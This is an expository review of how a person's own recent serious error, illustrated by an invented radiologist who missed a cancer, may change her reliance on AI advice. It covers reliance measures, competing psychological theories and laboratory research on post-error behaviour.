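# How a person's own recent serious error changes their reliance on machine advice

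## The question and how reliance is measured

Many people now make decisions with advice from a machine. For example, software marks suspicious areas on a scan, and a doctor usually decides whether to act on them, partly so that someone can catch the software's mistakes. But doctors also make mistakes, some of them serious, and then go back to work with the same software. Researchers know a fair amount about how people treat a machine after it errs (many avoid it even where it does better than they do, which is called algorithm aversion), but much less about how people treat it after making a serious error themselves.

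An invented case illustrates the question. A radiologist who reads screening mammograms, which are breast X-rays for women without symptoms, learns that a woman she cleared last year has breast cancer. She opens the old images and can see the tumour. The next morning, her AI tool flags a doubtful shadow on another woman's scan, the sort she would normally have looked at twice and dismissed.

Her use of the tool could change in three ways. She may accept more of its flags and call more women back for tests, because she no longer trusts her own eye. She may accept fewer, perhaps because she has resolved to look more carefully herself. Or she may accept about as many as before but choose the wrong ones, recalling women over harmless shadows and dismissing correct flags. A hospital that only counted accepted flags would miss this third change.

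### Switching, and weight on advice

Reliance is how far a person's final decision follows the machine's advice. What people say about their trust in a machine can be a poor guide to it. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, cite several experiments in which people's stated trust did not match their actual use of the machine. They add that for a patient with a suspected tumour, the diagnosis matters more than the radiographer's opinion of the software.

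Behaviour shows reliance only when the person and the machine disagree. If the radiologist already thought the shadow was suspicious, she may have agreed with the flag without relying on the tool. For that reason, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, exclude such cases from their measure. Most experiments therefore ask for two decisions, one before the advice and one after. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this design in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. A clinic whose software shows its flags from the start has no record of a first decision, which makes reliance much harder to measure from clinical records.

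For yes-or-no decisions, the usual measure is the switching rate. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define the level of reliance as the probability that the final decision matches the machine's when the person and machine initially disagreed. If a radiologist and the machine initially disagree on 100 scans and she switches to the machine's answer on 37, her level of reliance is 37%.

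For numerical judgments researchers use weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose she puts the chance of cancer at 10%, the tool puts it at 50%, and she settles on 20%. She has moved 10 points out of a possible 40, so the weight is 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the tool, and 1 would mean she adopted its figure. Most people stay closer to 0. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets, most of them about advice from other people, with 17,296 participants in total. On average, participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested the advice would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral, and 48% when it made the advisor sound expert.

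Averages like these can mislead because, as Love and colleagues explain, a mean weight of 0.3 could come from someone who always moves three tenths of the way to the advice, or from someone who ignores it seven times in ten and adopts it fully the other three. The difference could matter a good deal after a serious error, since a radiologist who has begun to hand over some cases entirely is relying on the tool differently from one who leans on it slightly more in every case. The formula also produces huge weights from small movements when the advice is close to the first estimate, because the denominator is tiny. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, dropped cases where the two were equal, along with weights above 2 or below −1.

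Studying a person's own error raises a further difficulty, because the error may change their first estimate. Suppose that after the missed cancer the radiologist looks at the same kind of shadow and starts at 30% instead of 10%. The tool shows 50%, and she ends at 35%. Her weight on advice is still 0.25, so by this measure her reliance has not changed. But her final estimate is now 35% instead of 20%, and she may well call back a woman she would earlier have sent home.

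### Accepting more is different from choosing better

Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. A person who becomes more willing to accept whatever the machine proposes can under-rely less but over-rely more. Their discernment, the ability to tell good advice from bad, need not change.

The table below illustrates this with invented numbers for 100 scans on which the radiologist and a tool initially disagreed. The only options are recall or no recall, so either the radiologist or the tool must be right. Before her error, she accepts 40% of the tool's right advice and 30% of its wrong advice. Afterwards, she accepts 70% of its right advice and 60% of its wrong advice. The table compares a good tool, which is right in 70 of the 100 disagreements, with a poor tool, which is right in 30.

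| Out of 100 disagreements | Good tool, before | Good tool, after | Poor tool, before | Poor tool, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 28 | 49 | 12 | 21 |
| Right advice rejected (under-reliance) | 42 | 21 | 18 | 9 |
| Wrong advice accepted (over-reliance) | 9 | 18 | 21 | 42 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 21 | 12 | 49 | 28 |
| Correct final decisions | 49 | 61 | 61 | 49 |

She switches 30 more times than before with either tool. As a result, she makes 12 more correct decisions with the good tool and 12 fewer with the poor one.

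Signal detection theory, a standard method for studying how people pick out a signal from noise, puts a number on each of the two things. Let H be the share of right advice that a person accepts and F the share of wrong advice that she accepts. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that one half becomes zero. A higher d′ means better discernment. A positive c means a general tendency to reject advice, and a negative c a tendency to accept it. In the table d′ is 0.27 in every column, while c goes from 0.39 before the error to −0.39 after it. Her readiness changed and her discernment did not.

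Now suppose she still accepts 37 proposals from the good tool, but 26 of them are right and 11 wrong, instead of 28 and 9. Her switching rate stays at 37%, but her correct decisions fall from 49 to 45. Her d′ falls almost to zero, so she chooses which proposals to accept hardly better than chance.

Real data look most like the cautious columns. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on subjects ranging from skin cancer to fake videos. When people disagreed with an AI, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. By the formulas above, those rates give a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly 0.6, which means that people were weak at telling good advice from bad and strongly inclined to keep their own answers. The AI was right in about three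 out of five disagreements. In that setting, someone who became generally more compliant after an error would probably have made better decisions, although Berger and colleagues also show that taking more advice can hurt where the human is the better judge. Whether a rise in reliance after an error is good or bad therefore depends on how the person and the machine compare.

Some of the scores in use mix these things together. One formula for over-reliance in Raees and Papangelis's review divides the number of times a person gave up a right answer for a wrong one by the total number of disagreements. The radiologist in the table has the same habits with both tools, but by this formula she scores 9% with the good tool and 21% with the poor one, even before any serious error. Von Felten and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring responses to right advice and wrong advice separately.

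Guo and colleagues go further and object to judging reliance by single outcomes at all, since a person can sensibly follow advice that then proves wrong. They compare the person's results with those of two ideal decision-makers who have the same information, the second of whom must also accept the same share of advice as she does. The gap between the two ideals is what the person loses by relying too much or too little, and the gap between the second ideal and the person is what she loses by accepting advice on the wrong cases. This is the clearest way to tell the radiologist's three possible changes apart, but it requires her unaided decisions and the correct answer for every case, and researchers seldom have both outside a laboratory.

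Overall accuracy is not an adequate measure of reliance. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, some alone and some with AI help. Accuracy did not differ between the groups, but those who saw AI recommendations needed less evidence to answer yes. This threshold concerns the task rather than the advice, and the two are easy to confuse after a missed cancer. A radiologist who has become afraid of missing tumours will recall more women whatever the tool shows. She will accept more of its flags and overrule it more often on scans it passes as clear. Anyone who examined only the flags would report greater reliance, when the change was in her standard for suspecting cancer.

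### What kind of error, and how serious

The word "error" can refer to several different events here, which give different evidence about whether the person or the machine is the better judge. An own error is a wrong decision that the person made alone or by overriding the machine. A machine error is wrong advice, whether or not anyone followed it. A joint error occurs when the person follows wrong advice from the machine. Bad luck is a sound decision with a bad result. An adverse event is harm to a patient from care, with or without an error. The US Institute of Medicine's report *To Err Is Human*, which *Overview of medical errors and adverse events* summarises, defines an error as failing to carry out an action as intended or following the wrong plan, whether or not it causes harm. A patient can bleed after a fully justified biopsy without anyone having made an error, and a radiologist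 can make an error by overlooking a shadow that turns out to be a harmless cyst.

In mammography, even specialists find it hard to separate a reader's own error from bad luck. For *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, two experienced radiologists reviewed 729 cancer cases in which the routine readers had passed an earlier scan as normal. They sorted the earlier scans into those with a cancer that the readers had missed, those with signs too slight to act on, and those on which they could see no cancer even knowing where it later appeared. Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues (2026), in *Why we still miss breast cancers*, say that nearly half of missed cancers are visible in retrospect, and class these as true errors of perception. That is probably too strict, because knowing the outcome changes what a reader sees. In a comparison by Harvey and colleagues, cited in Brady's *Error and discrepancy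 in radiology* (2016), readers who did not know the outcome found signs of cancer in 41% of earlier mammograms from women later diagnosed with it, and readers who knew found signs in 75%. The invented radiologist also knows the diagnosis when she looks at last year's images, so she may be blaming herself for something that a careful colleague would also have passed as normal.

Studies often observe only one of these events. A hospital database may record the complication but not whether anyone erred, while a survey of clinicians records what they believe they did wrong. A laboratory experiment can establish exactly who was wrong on each trial, but the mistakes are small.

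The seriousness of an error depends partly on the harm, partly on the person's responsibility for it, and partly on her exposure to blame from patients, colleagues or a court. Errors often rate high on one of these and low on another. Brady notes research in which the results of malpractice suits were more closely related to the degree of the patient's injury than to any negligence by the doctor, so a blameless decision with a terrible outcome can have worse consequences for a doctor than a careless one that harmed nobody. Such events also traumatise some clinicians, who are known in the literature as "second victims", though the term is disputed.

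Most experiments on machine advice don't involve a serious error, because a wrong answer in their tasks harms nobody and is soon forgotten. Bogert and colleagues asked people to guess how many heads there were in photographs of crowds, and paid them $1.50, with a 50-cent bonus for the most accurate fifth. Love and colleagues had participants estimate the proportion of blue to orange in a patch of coloured pixels. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, on tasks that included sorting birds and solving mazes. The reviewers also note that few researchers have tracked how reliance changes over time.

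Studies of serious errors follow doctors after a patient has come to harm and record which treatment the doctors choose next or how they say they feel, but most of these studies don't involve machine advice. Applying their results to the radiologist and her tool means assuming that whatever changes a doctor's choice of treatment also changes how she responds to a flag on a screen. The laboratory results apply to her only if a wrong guess about coloured pixels affects a person in the same way as a missed cancer, though less strongly.

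## What theories predict after an error

Most of the theories that apply to the radiologist the morning after her error are general theories of confidence, learning, blame or stress. Few were developed with a clinician's mistake in mind, but each implies something about how she will treat the machine's next flag, and these implications conflict. Several of the theories could also hold at once, because a person can lose confidence and fear a lawsuit in the same week.

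### Self-confidence against trust

According to a long-standing account in engineering psychology, people use automation when they trust it more than they trust their own judgment. On this account, the missed cancer lowers the radiologist's self-confidence, meaning how likely she thinks she is to be right. Her trust in the tool stays the same, so she accepts its answer more often.

The best-known evidence is a 1994 paper by John Lee and Neville Moray, which drew on four experiments from Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992). Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, with three controls they could work by hand or leave to automatic controllers. Lee introduced faults and repeatedly asked the operators how much they trusted the automation and how confident they were in their manual control. Each fault affected trust over several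 trials. In the second experiment, a statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's personal bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three controllers. A third experiment with different faults showed the same pattern. Models of this type also predict what a person does next from their earlier behaviour, so habit probably explains part of that success.

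Another result from the same simulated plant fits the account badly. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) report that very few operators switched to the automation when disturbances made manual control difficult. They kept to manual control even when it led to a catastrophic failure. Switching took no more keystrokes than carrying on, so effort doesn't explain their persistence. Of the events in these experiments, the disturbances came closest to showing operators that their own control was failing, although they were not the operators' own mistakes.

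The account holds only if an error lowers self-confidence and lower self-confidence raises reliance. Evidence on the second condition is mixed. Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, gave people changing runs of good and bad experiences with an AI, and found that self-confidence, not confidence in the AI, determined whether they accepted its suggestions. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, found that students who trusted an alarm system more relied on it more, but that their self-confidence made no difference. The 80 students picked out faulty products, first alone and then with the system, whose signals were right either 90% or 70% of the time. The students' own ability lay roughly between the two. However, Wiczorek and Meyer asked for a single confidence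 rating after each block of trials and compared different students, so their study is little evidence of what happens when one person's confidence drops. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, the effect was in the predicted direction but tiny. A one-unit rise in self-confidence went with a fall of 0.03 in the weight on advice, from a baseline of 0.51.

It is also doubtful that doing badly reliably lowers self-confidence. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, ran three experiments on tasks such as managing a warehouse and detecting hostile ships. People used the automation more the further their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, but making the warehouse task harder did not change their self-confidence. Patton also cites earlier studies by Riley and by de Vries and colleagues, in which people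 who did badly by hand were no more likely to use the automation. A serious error may well lower confidence where these tasks did not, because a missed cancer that a colleague points to on an old image is much harder to overlook than a mediocre score.

Trust and self-confidence are probably not independent either, as *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) points out. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that people's self-confidence drifts towards the confidence an AI expresses, though less so when they learn immediately whether each decision was right. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 people to plan events, with AI advice if they wanted it. Those who asked for advice tended to be less confident in themselves and more confident in the AI. In a second study, with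 300 people, the researchers gave advice at random, and receiving it raised people's confidence in both themselves and the AI. So if the radiologist relies more on the tool because she has lost confidence, using it may restore her confidence, and the increased reliance may not last.

The clearest evidence against the account would be a finding that people who lost self-confidence after an error but kept their trust in the machine did not rely on it more.

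### What one error is worth as evidence

A rational radiologist who has missed a cancer would treat the miss as one more piece of evidence about her accuracy. How much she should revise her estimate depends on how much evidence she already has.

Suppose she has learned the true outcome of 200 doubtful scans and judged 180 of them correctly, so she believes that she is right 90% of the time. Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. In its simplest application here, her belief works like a tally of right and wrong cases, and one more error adds 1 to the total:

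180 / (200 + 1) = 89.6%

Her estimate falls by less than half a percentage point.

Suppose instead that she missed the cancer on a new type of scan. She had expected to be right 90% of the time on these too, but only because she is good at the old type. She held that belief about as firmly as if she had read five of the new scans, so her tally was 4.5 right out of 5. One error makes it 4.5 out of 6, or 75%, so the same mistake lowers her estimate by 15 points.

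For reliance, what matters is who is likely to be right when she and the tool disagree. Let p be her accuracy and m the tool's, and assume that their errors are unrelated. In a yes-or-no decision, the chance that the tool is right, given that they disagree, is

m(1 − p) / [m(1 − p) + p(1 − m)]

If the tool is right 85% of the time on both types of scan, the formula gives these results:

| Her situation | Her estimate of her own accuracy | Chance that the tool is right when they disagree |
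|---|---|---|
| Before the error | 90% | 39% |
| After an error on a familiar type of scan | 89.6% | 40% |
| After an error on a new type of scan | 75% | 65% |

She should keep trusting her own judgment on familiar scans, where it would take 12 errors in a row to bring her estimate of her own accuracy below the tool's 85%. She should now defer to the tool on the new scans. Her reliance would rise only where she has good reason to doubt herself, so her discernment across all her work would improve if her estimates are sound.

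The tool's part in the error also matters. If it flagged the cancer and she overrode it, the error is evidence for the tool and against her. If she made the error by following the tool's advice, the error is evidence against both. When both have long track records, one error should change little in either case.

The harm an error causes is not evidence about a radiologist's accuracy. Suppose she wrongly clears two women, and one recovers after treatment while the other dies. Each case counts as one error, and the death doesn't show that she reads scans any less accurately. If she had underestimated how bad a miss can be, the death may give her a reason to recall more women. That would lower her threshold for suspecting cancer without changing her view of whether she or the machine judges better. People do not separate harm from accuracy when they judge machines. In *Toward quantifying trust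 dynamics*, participants lost trust in automation after it failed, but partly forgave failures that did no damage.

A strong reaction to one error can still be rational. Many wrong clearances are discovered years later or never, so fewer than 180 of her past judgments may have been correct, and one discovered miss may mean there are others. She may also suspect that her skill has changed, perhaps because she is tired or her eyesight is failing. If she therefore counts only her last 20 cases, 18 of which she judged correctly, the new error lowers her estimated accuracy from 90% to 86%.

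People can make such comparisons in simple tasks. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) told students that an algorithm was right 70% of the time and had them judge mammograms or the direction of moving dots. The typical student was right about 95% of the time on easier items and 52% on harder ones, and students were selective about when they relied on the algorithm. But better self-knowledge may fix only part of the problem. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) had participants predict people's incomes with AI advice. Helping participants match their confidence to their accuracy reduced under-reliance but not over-reliance.

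A large change in reliance on machine advice would count against rational updating if the person erred on a familiar kind of case and had no reason to think her skill had changed. A larger change after a harmful error than after the same error without harm would also count against it.

### Switching after a loss

Win-stay, lose-shift is a much simpler rule, in which a person repeats a choice after a good result and changes it after a bad one. *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors* links it to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's law of effect, by which people keep doing what has succeeded and drop what has failed. The rule needs little memory and works very well in some games. Nowak and Sigmund, for example, showed that it succeeds in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate.

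Under this rule, the direction of the change depends on what the person did just before the loss. The radiologist should now defer to the tool if she had overridden it, and stop deferring if she had followed it. Neither her long record nor the quality of her decision matters, so bad luck should change her reliance on the tool as much as a real error.

It is less obvious which choice she would abandon. She might shift from overriding the tool to deferring to it, or from dismissing doubtful shadows to recalling the women who have them. Either change would lead her to accept more of the tool's flags. But if the tool clears a scan that she finds slightly suspicious, deferring would mean sending the woman home, while recalling her would mean overruling the tool. If she had no machine advice when she missed the cancer, the rule predicts only the change in how she treats doubtful shadows.

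Win-stay, lose-shift is a poor general description of how people behave. In *Examining neuroanatomical correlates of win-stay, lose-shift behaviour*, about 850 people switched their choice after only 44% of losses. *Lose-Shift Responding in Humans Is Promoted by Increased Cognitive Load* reports that young children switched after a loss, as did adults who had a second demanding task, but adults who could concentrate hardly did so. *Investigation of Biases and Compensatory Strategies* found that, in a card-sorting task, people stayed less after wins and switched less after losses as outcomes became more uncertain. This is a reason to doubt that the rule applies in medicine, although some studies of obstetricians suggest that they switch after a complicated birth.

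The rule of switching after a loss might also explain an odd result that Liang and colleagues cite from Arkes and colleagues. Participants picked out honours students from their grades, with the help of a formula that was right 70% of the time. They departed from the formula more often when they received feedback than when they did not. With feedback, people who switch after losses would often have a reason to drop the formula, because it was wrong three times in ten.

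In *Behavioural and neural modulation of win-stay but not lose-shift strategies*, Forder and Dyson (2016) varied how much players of rock, paper, scissors could win or lose. Players stayed with a winning choice more often when wins were worth more, but the size of a loss did not affect how often they switched after losing. If that held in a hospital, a fatal miss would change a doctor's behaviour no more than a trivial one. I would not expect a result from a quick game to carry over that far, but the prediction is definite and conflicts with the common assumption that worse errors have larger effects.

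### Explaining the error away

People have a motive to avoid concluding that they are bad at their job. The radiologist can tell herself that the image was poor, or that any colleague would have made the same mistake. If she believes this, she stays confident in herself and relies on the tool as much as before. If she made the mistake by following the tool, the easiest excuse is that the tool misled her, so her reliance on it should fall.

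The operators who persisted with manual control until the simulated plant failed fit this account. So do the students in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, whose confidence in their own work was about equal to their trust in the better alarm system, although it clearly outperformed them. Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments on algorithm aversion also fit, because people forgave their own errors more readily than an algorithm's. However, Chong and colleagues found that people often blamed themselves for the AI's failures and kept relying on a poor AI, which is the opposite of self-protection.

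An unchanged switching rate would not necessarily mean that people had explained their errors away, because a rational person with a long record would also hardly change. The new type of scan is a better test because the radiologist has only a short record with it. After a miss, she should defer much more if she is rational, but not if she is protecting her self-image. She could also be shown a colleague's identical miss. If their records were alike, and she treated the colleague's miss as strong evidence about the colleague but her own as no evidence about herself, self-protection would be the likelier explanation.

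Her excuse may also be true, since hindsight makes a tumour on an old image look more obvious than it was.

### Choosing what is easier to defend

After one missed cancer, a second would look like a pattern. The radiologist may therefore start to practise defensively, choosing whatever she could most easily justify to a patient's lawyer or her head of department. If she dismisses a flag and cancer appears, the record will show that the tool flagged it. If she accepts a flag and the finding is harmless, the patient will have had an unnecessary test, but few people will blame the radiologist. She will therefore accept more flags, whether or not they are correct.

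A theory based on blame predicts that after an error, people move towards the choice that is easier to defend, which is not always following the machine. When the tool marks a scan as clear, agreeing with it could be harder to defend, so the person reading it might overrule the tool more often. In other kinds of work, following a machine against normal practice could look worse than ignoring it. Research on liability has to establish which choice people punish. The same error could therefore raise reliance in one hospital and lower it in another.

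What people are held accountable for also affects their reliance on advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants whose pay depended on accuracy sought AI advice less, overrode it more and answered more accurately. The paper compares this with an earlier finding by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick that holding people accountable for accuracy reduced over-reliance. A radiologist therefore has a reason to examine each flag more carefully if she expects her department to ask whether she was right, and a reason to follow the software if she expects it to ask only whether she did so.

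This account would be less plausible if an error that nobody else knew about changed reliance as much as one that led to a complaint, or if reliance stayed the same when an institution changed its rules about blame.

### Distress

A radiologist who keeps thinking about a cancer she missed has less attention for the scan in front of her. She may fail to notice that a flag from the machine is wrong, or hastily dismiss a correct one. She would become worse at telling correct flags from wrong ones, but the overall share she accepts could rise, fall or stay the same.

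*Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (2012), by Francesca Gino, Alison Wood Brooks and Maurice Schweitzer, seems to be the most relevant research. In one of its eight experiments, students estimated strangers' weights from photographs, watched a film clip about either a climbing accident or fish, and then revised their estimates, with advice if they wanted it. Across the experiments, anxious participants had less self-confidence, took more advice and failed to tell good advice from bad. Anger made people take less advice.

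These results now deserve little weight. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025 after allegations of research misconduct and fraud, as GBH News reported in *In extremely rare move Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). Brooks and Schweitzer say on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators record the origins of their data, that she was involved in collecting the data for five of the eight experiments and that they do not know about the other three. They also say that the data needed to reproduce the results are not available for any of the eight. Other researchers therefore cannot check the findings, though this does not show that they are false. Even if the findings are sound, the anxiety in that experiment came from a film, not from the participants' own mistakes.

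Other research on emotion and advice does little to support the account. *Anxiety Selectively Increases Information-Seeking in Response to Large Changes* describes two small laboratory studies, with 42 and 48 participants, in which anxious people sought more information only after large changes in their environment. Leon, Weidemann and Bailey (2025), in *Age, Anger, and Gratitude*, tried to make 132 adults feel angry, grateful or neutral before they took advice. The attempt failed, and participants' general mood was unrelated to how much advice they used.

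The idea that stress harms decisions in general has better support. In *Trait Anxiety Leads to "Better" Performance?*, acute stress led people to neglect long-term rewards and adjust less to risk, although those with more anxious personalities may have coped better with some decisions. *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures*, which concerns firefighters, describes laboratory evidence that acute stress reduces deliberation and makes people fall back on rules and habits. A radiologist who usually accepts the machine's flags would then accept more of them, while one who usually trusts her own eye would accept fewer. If worry occupies the mind as a second task does, distress could also make people more likely to switch choices after a loss.

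Distress would be a poor explanation if clinicians who were badly upset by an error told good advice from bad as well as before.

### The predictions compared

The table shows what each theory predicts after a person's own error and after a joint error, in which the person followed wrong advice. The last column gives predictions about discernment after the person's own error.

| Account | Readiness to accept advice after an own error | Readiness to accept advice after a joint error | Discernment after an own error |
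|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence comparison | Rises | Rises if self-confidence falls more than trust, and falls if trust drops more | Stays the same if confidence falls equally on all cases |
| Rational updating | Hardly changes on familiar cases, and can rise sharply on new types | Hardly changes if both have long records, and falls if only the machine's is short | Stays the same or improves |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Rises if the person overrode the machine; no clear prediction if there was no advice | Falls | Does not improve, because the rule ignores the quality of the advice |
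| Self-protection | Stays the same | Falls if the person blames the machine | Stays the same |
| Blame avoidance | Rises where following is easier to defend, and falls where it is harder | Same as after an own error | Falls where the defensible choice differs from the better one |
| Distress | No fixed direction | No fixed direction | Falls |

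## Laboratory studies of the decision that follows an error

Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied what people do straight after a mistake, mostly with tasks so fast that one participant can make a hundred mistakes in an hour. These tasks can be used to test whether an error makes the next decision more careful or more distracted, a point on which the theories above disagree. They usually involve no advice, so they cannot show whether an error changes reliance on a machine.

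### Slower after a mistake

In the flanker task, a standard test, participants press a left or right button to show which way an arrow points while trying to ignore the arrows around it. Derrfuss, Danielmeier and colleagues (2021), in *Unbiased post-error slowing in interference tasks*, analysed a version with 1,088 trials. The central arrow appeared for 33 milliseconds, and on half of the trials the four arrows around it pointed the opposite way. Participants got about 5% of trials wrong when the arrows agreed and 30% when they conflicted.

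People usually respond more slowly on the trial after a mistake, an effect psychologists call post-error slowing. In one experiment, the slowing averaged 74 milliseconds when the next trial began 250 milliseconds after the response, and 24 milliseconds when it began 700 milliseconds after. With the shorter gap, responses after errors were about a fifth slower than usual.

These averages come from only 353 of the 803 participants. The researchers excluded most of the others for having too few usable trials around their errors. A specialist who seldom errs is probably more like the excluded participants than the included ones.

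The usual explanation for slower decisions after an error is that people become more cautious and require more evidence before deciding. *Testing theories of post-error slowing* supports this explanation. The researchers fitted a mathematical model of evidence-gathering to a very large set of decisions about whether strings of letters were words. They found that the slowing came mainly from greater caution, with a smaller change in people's bias towards one answer, and found no sign of distraction.

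Notebaert, Houtman and colleagues (2009), in *Post-error slowing*, proposed a different explanation, the orienting account. Most responses in these tasks are correct, so errors are rare, and on this account rare events draw attention away from the task. To separate this effect from caution, they had students name the colour of a square by pressing one of four buttons, while a program adjusted the brightness of the squares to keep each student's accuracy at about 75%, 55% or 35%. At 35%, correct responses were rarer than errors.

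Students slowed by 25 milliseconds after an error when they were usually right, and by 50 milliseconds after a correct answer when they were usually wrong. At the middle level of accuracy, there was no reliable difference. Caution doesn't explain the slowing after correct answers.

In a second experiment, a tone unrelated to the student's performance followed each response. Students were 9 milliseconds slower after a rare tone than after a common one, and 25 milliseconds slower after an error than after a correct answer. Notebaert and colleagues suggest that the tones had less effect because they were irrelevant, and claim only that rarity explains at least part of the slowing. That seems right, although each experiment had just 16 participants. The claim also fits two later experiments in *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, in which people made the wrong movement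 on 69% and 76% of trials and did not slow down afterwards.

A radiologist made more cautious by an error would study both the scan and the tool's flag for longer, and might choose better between them. One distracted by the error would also take longer, but would choose worse. Slower decisions after an error are therefore poor evidence that someone is checking the machine's advice more carefully.

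### Accuracy on the next decision

Accuracy should help decide between the two explanations. *The Pupillary Orienting Response Predicts Adaptive Behavioral Adjustment after Errors* explains that caution should make people more accurate than usual after an error, while distraction should make them less accurate. Studies have found both. *Different temporal dynamics after conflicts and errors in children and adults* attributes much of the disagreement to timing, because the studies it reviews tended to find better accuracy when the next trial came after a long gap and worse accuracy when it came after a short one. In one theory that fits this pattern, an error first interrupts what the person is doing and draws their attention to what went wrong, and the person adjusts only after that.

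The task itself can also lower accuracy after an error. In the colour experiment, students made many more errors after errors than after correct answers, at every level of success the program set. But the program took several trials to brighten the squares after a run of mistakes, so the trial after an error was usually hard. In the experiment with tones, where the brightness never changed, errors did not affect accuracy on the next trial.

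More recent experiments suggest that a longer gap does not fully solve the problem. In most tasks people choose when to respond, so they may make up for poorer thinking by taking more time. Adkins, Zhang and Lee (2024), in *People are more error-prone after committing an error*, removed that option by requiring participants to press a key exactly two seconds into each trial. The symbol showing which of four keys to press could appear at any moment before then, so participants had nearly two seconds to think in some trials and almost none in others.

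Participants were less accurate after an error even when they had more than a second to prepare. The researchers estimated how often people pressed the right key when they had enough time to work it out. When trials followed each other without a break, this rate fell from 96% after a correct response to 91% after an error. With a two-second break, the drop was smaller, from 97% to 95%.

When participants made a second error, they were unusually likely to press the same key again. This is the opposite of switching after a loss, although an accidental key press is not really a choice. One correct response removed most of the effect. Adkins and colleagues think that people may normally slow down to compensate for this tendency, in which case slowing would be useful even though accuracy does not rise. They cannot completely rule out that a spell of inattention caused both errors, but participants'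 timing did not get worse around their mistakes, and it probably would have if their minds had wandered.

An error can worsen decisions made in the next second or two, and people may become more accurate after that. The evidence for this later improvement is less consistent than the evidence that people slow down after an error.

### What to compare the next decision with

Some of the slowing in older studies may not have been caused by errors. Dutilh, van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues (2012) explain how in *How to measure post-error slowing*. Suppose a participant gets tired halfway through an experiment and becomes slower and less accurate. Most of the errors, and therefore most of the trials that follow errors, will come from the slow second half, while most of the trials that follow correct answers will come from the fast first half. On average the participant will be slower after errors,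 even if no error affected the next response.

The researchers simulated 100,000 trials in which errors had no effect but motivation declined steadily. The usual calculation still produced 53 milliseconds of slowing, about as large as many real results. A gradual loss of caution can instead hide real slowing, because participants get faster and make more errors as they become careless. Nine of the 14 most-cited papers that measured slowing after errors had used the usual calculation.

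Dutilh and colleagues recommend comparing the trial after each error with the trial just before it, since both come from the same stretch of the experiment. But Pfister and Foerster (2021), in *How to measure post-error slowing*, point out that this comparison overstates the slowing because people tend to speed up just before a mistake. In data from Derrfuss and colleagues, it raises the measured slowing from 74 to 91 milliseconds when the gap between trials is short and from 24 to 38 when it is long. They also found that a different mix of easy and hard trials before and after errors could add another 16 milliseconds, unless researchers averaged the easy and hard trials separately.

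Hospital records have the same problem on a longer timescale. If the radiologist is exhausted for a month, she may miss a cancer and also accept more of her tool's flags because agreeing is quicker than disputing them. A researcher who compares the weeks after the miss with her average for the year will seem to find that the error increased her reliance, when fatigue caused both the error and the increase. Comparing those weeks with the days just before the miss would remove much of this distortion, but could introduce another if she had been rushing through her scans in those days and ignoring the tool. Researchers using records need both comparisons, and they need to know whether the scans themselves became harder.

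### A slip and a serious error

Participants in these tasks usually know about an error at once. Notebaert and colleagues cite an experiment by Nieuwenhuis and others in which people slowed down only after errors they had noticed. The radiologist did not notice her error when she made it, so her equivalent of the next trial is the first scan she reads after hearing about the diagnosis, perhaps a year later.

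Even that scan may come hours after the news, and she will probably read the next few scans correctly. In the experiments by Adkins and colleagues, one correct response removed most of the disruption. Post-error slowing is therefore a poor explanation for a change in her work that lasts for weeks.

A serious error might still disrupt attention for much longer than a slip. Serious errors are rarer, and according to *Errors Disrupt Subsequent Early Attentional Processes*, people slow down more after an error when they make fewer errors. The person who made a serious error will also remember it, and clinicians often report lasting distress after harming a patient. Experiments with errors that participants forget cannot test whether such distress keeps disrupting clinicians' work.

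Reactions to small errors may be connected to life outside the laboratory. Derrfuss and colleagues cite a study in which people who slowed less after errors had more failures of self-control in daily life. However, a stable difference between people is not evidence of how one serious error affects any of them.

### Anxiety and other emotions

An emotion can last for hours after a trial ends, so experiments that make people anxious before offering them advice come closer to the radiologist's situation. The main ones are the eight in *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern*, by Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer. These experiments had 979 participants in total, mostly students, and the advice came from people, not machines. Other researchers cannot check the data.

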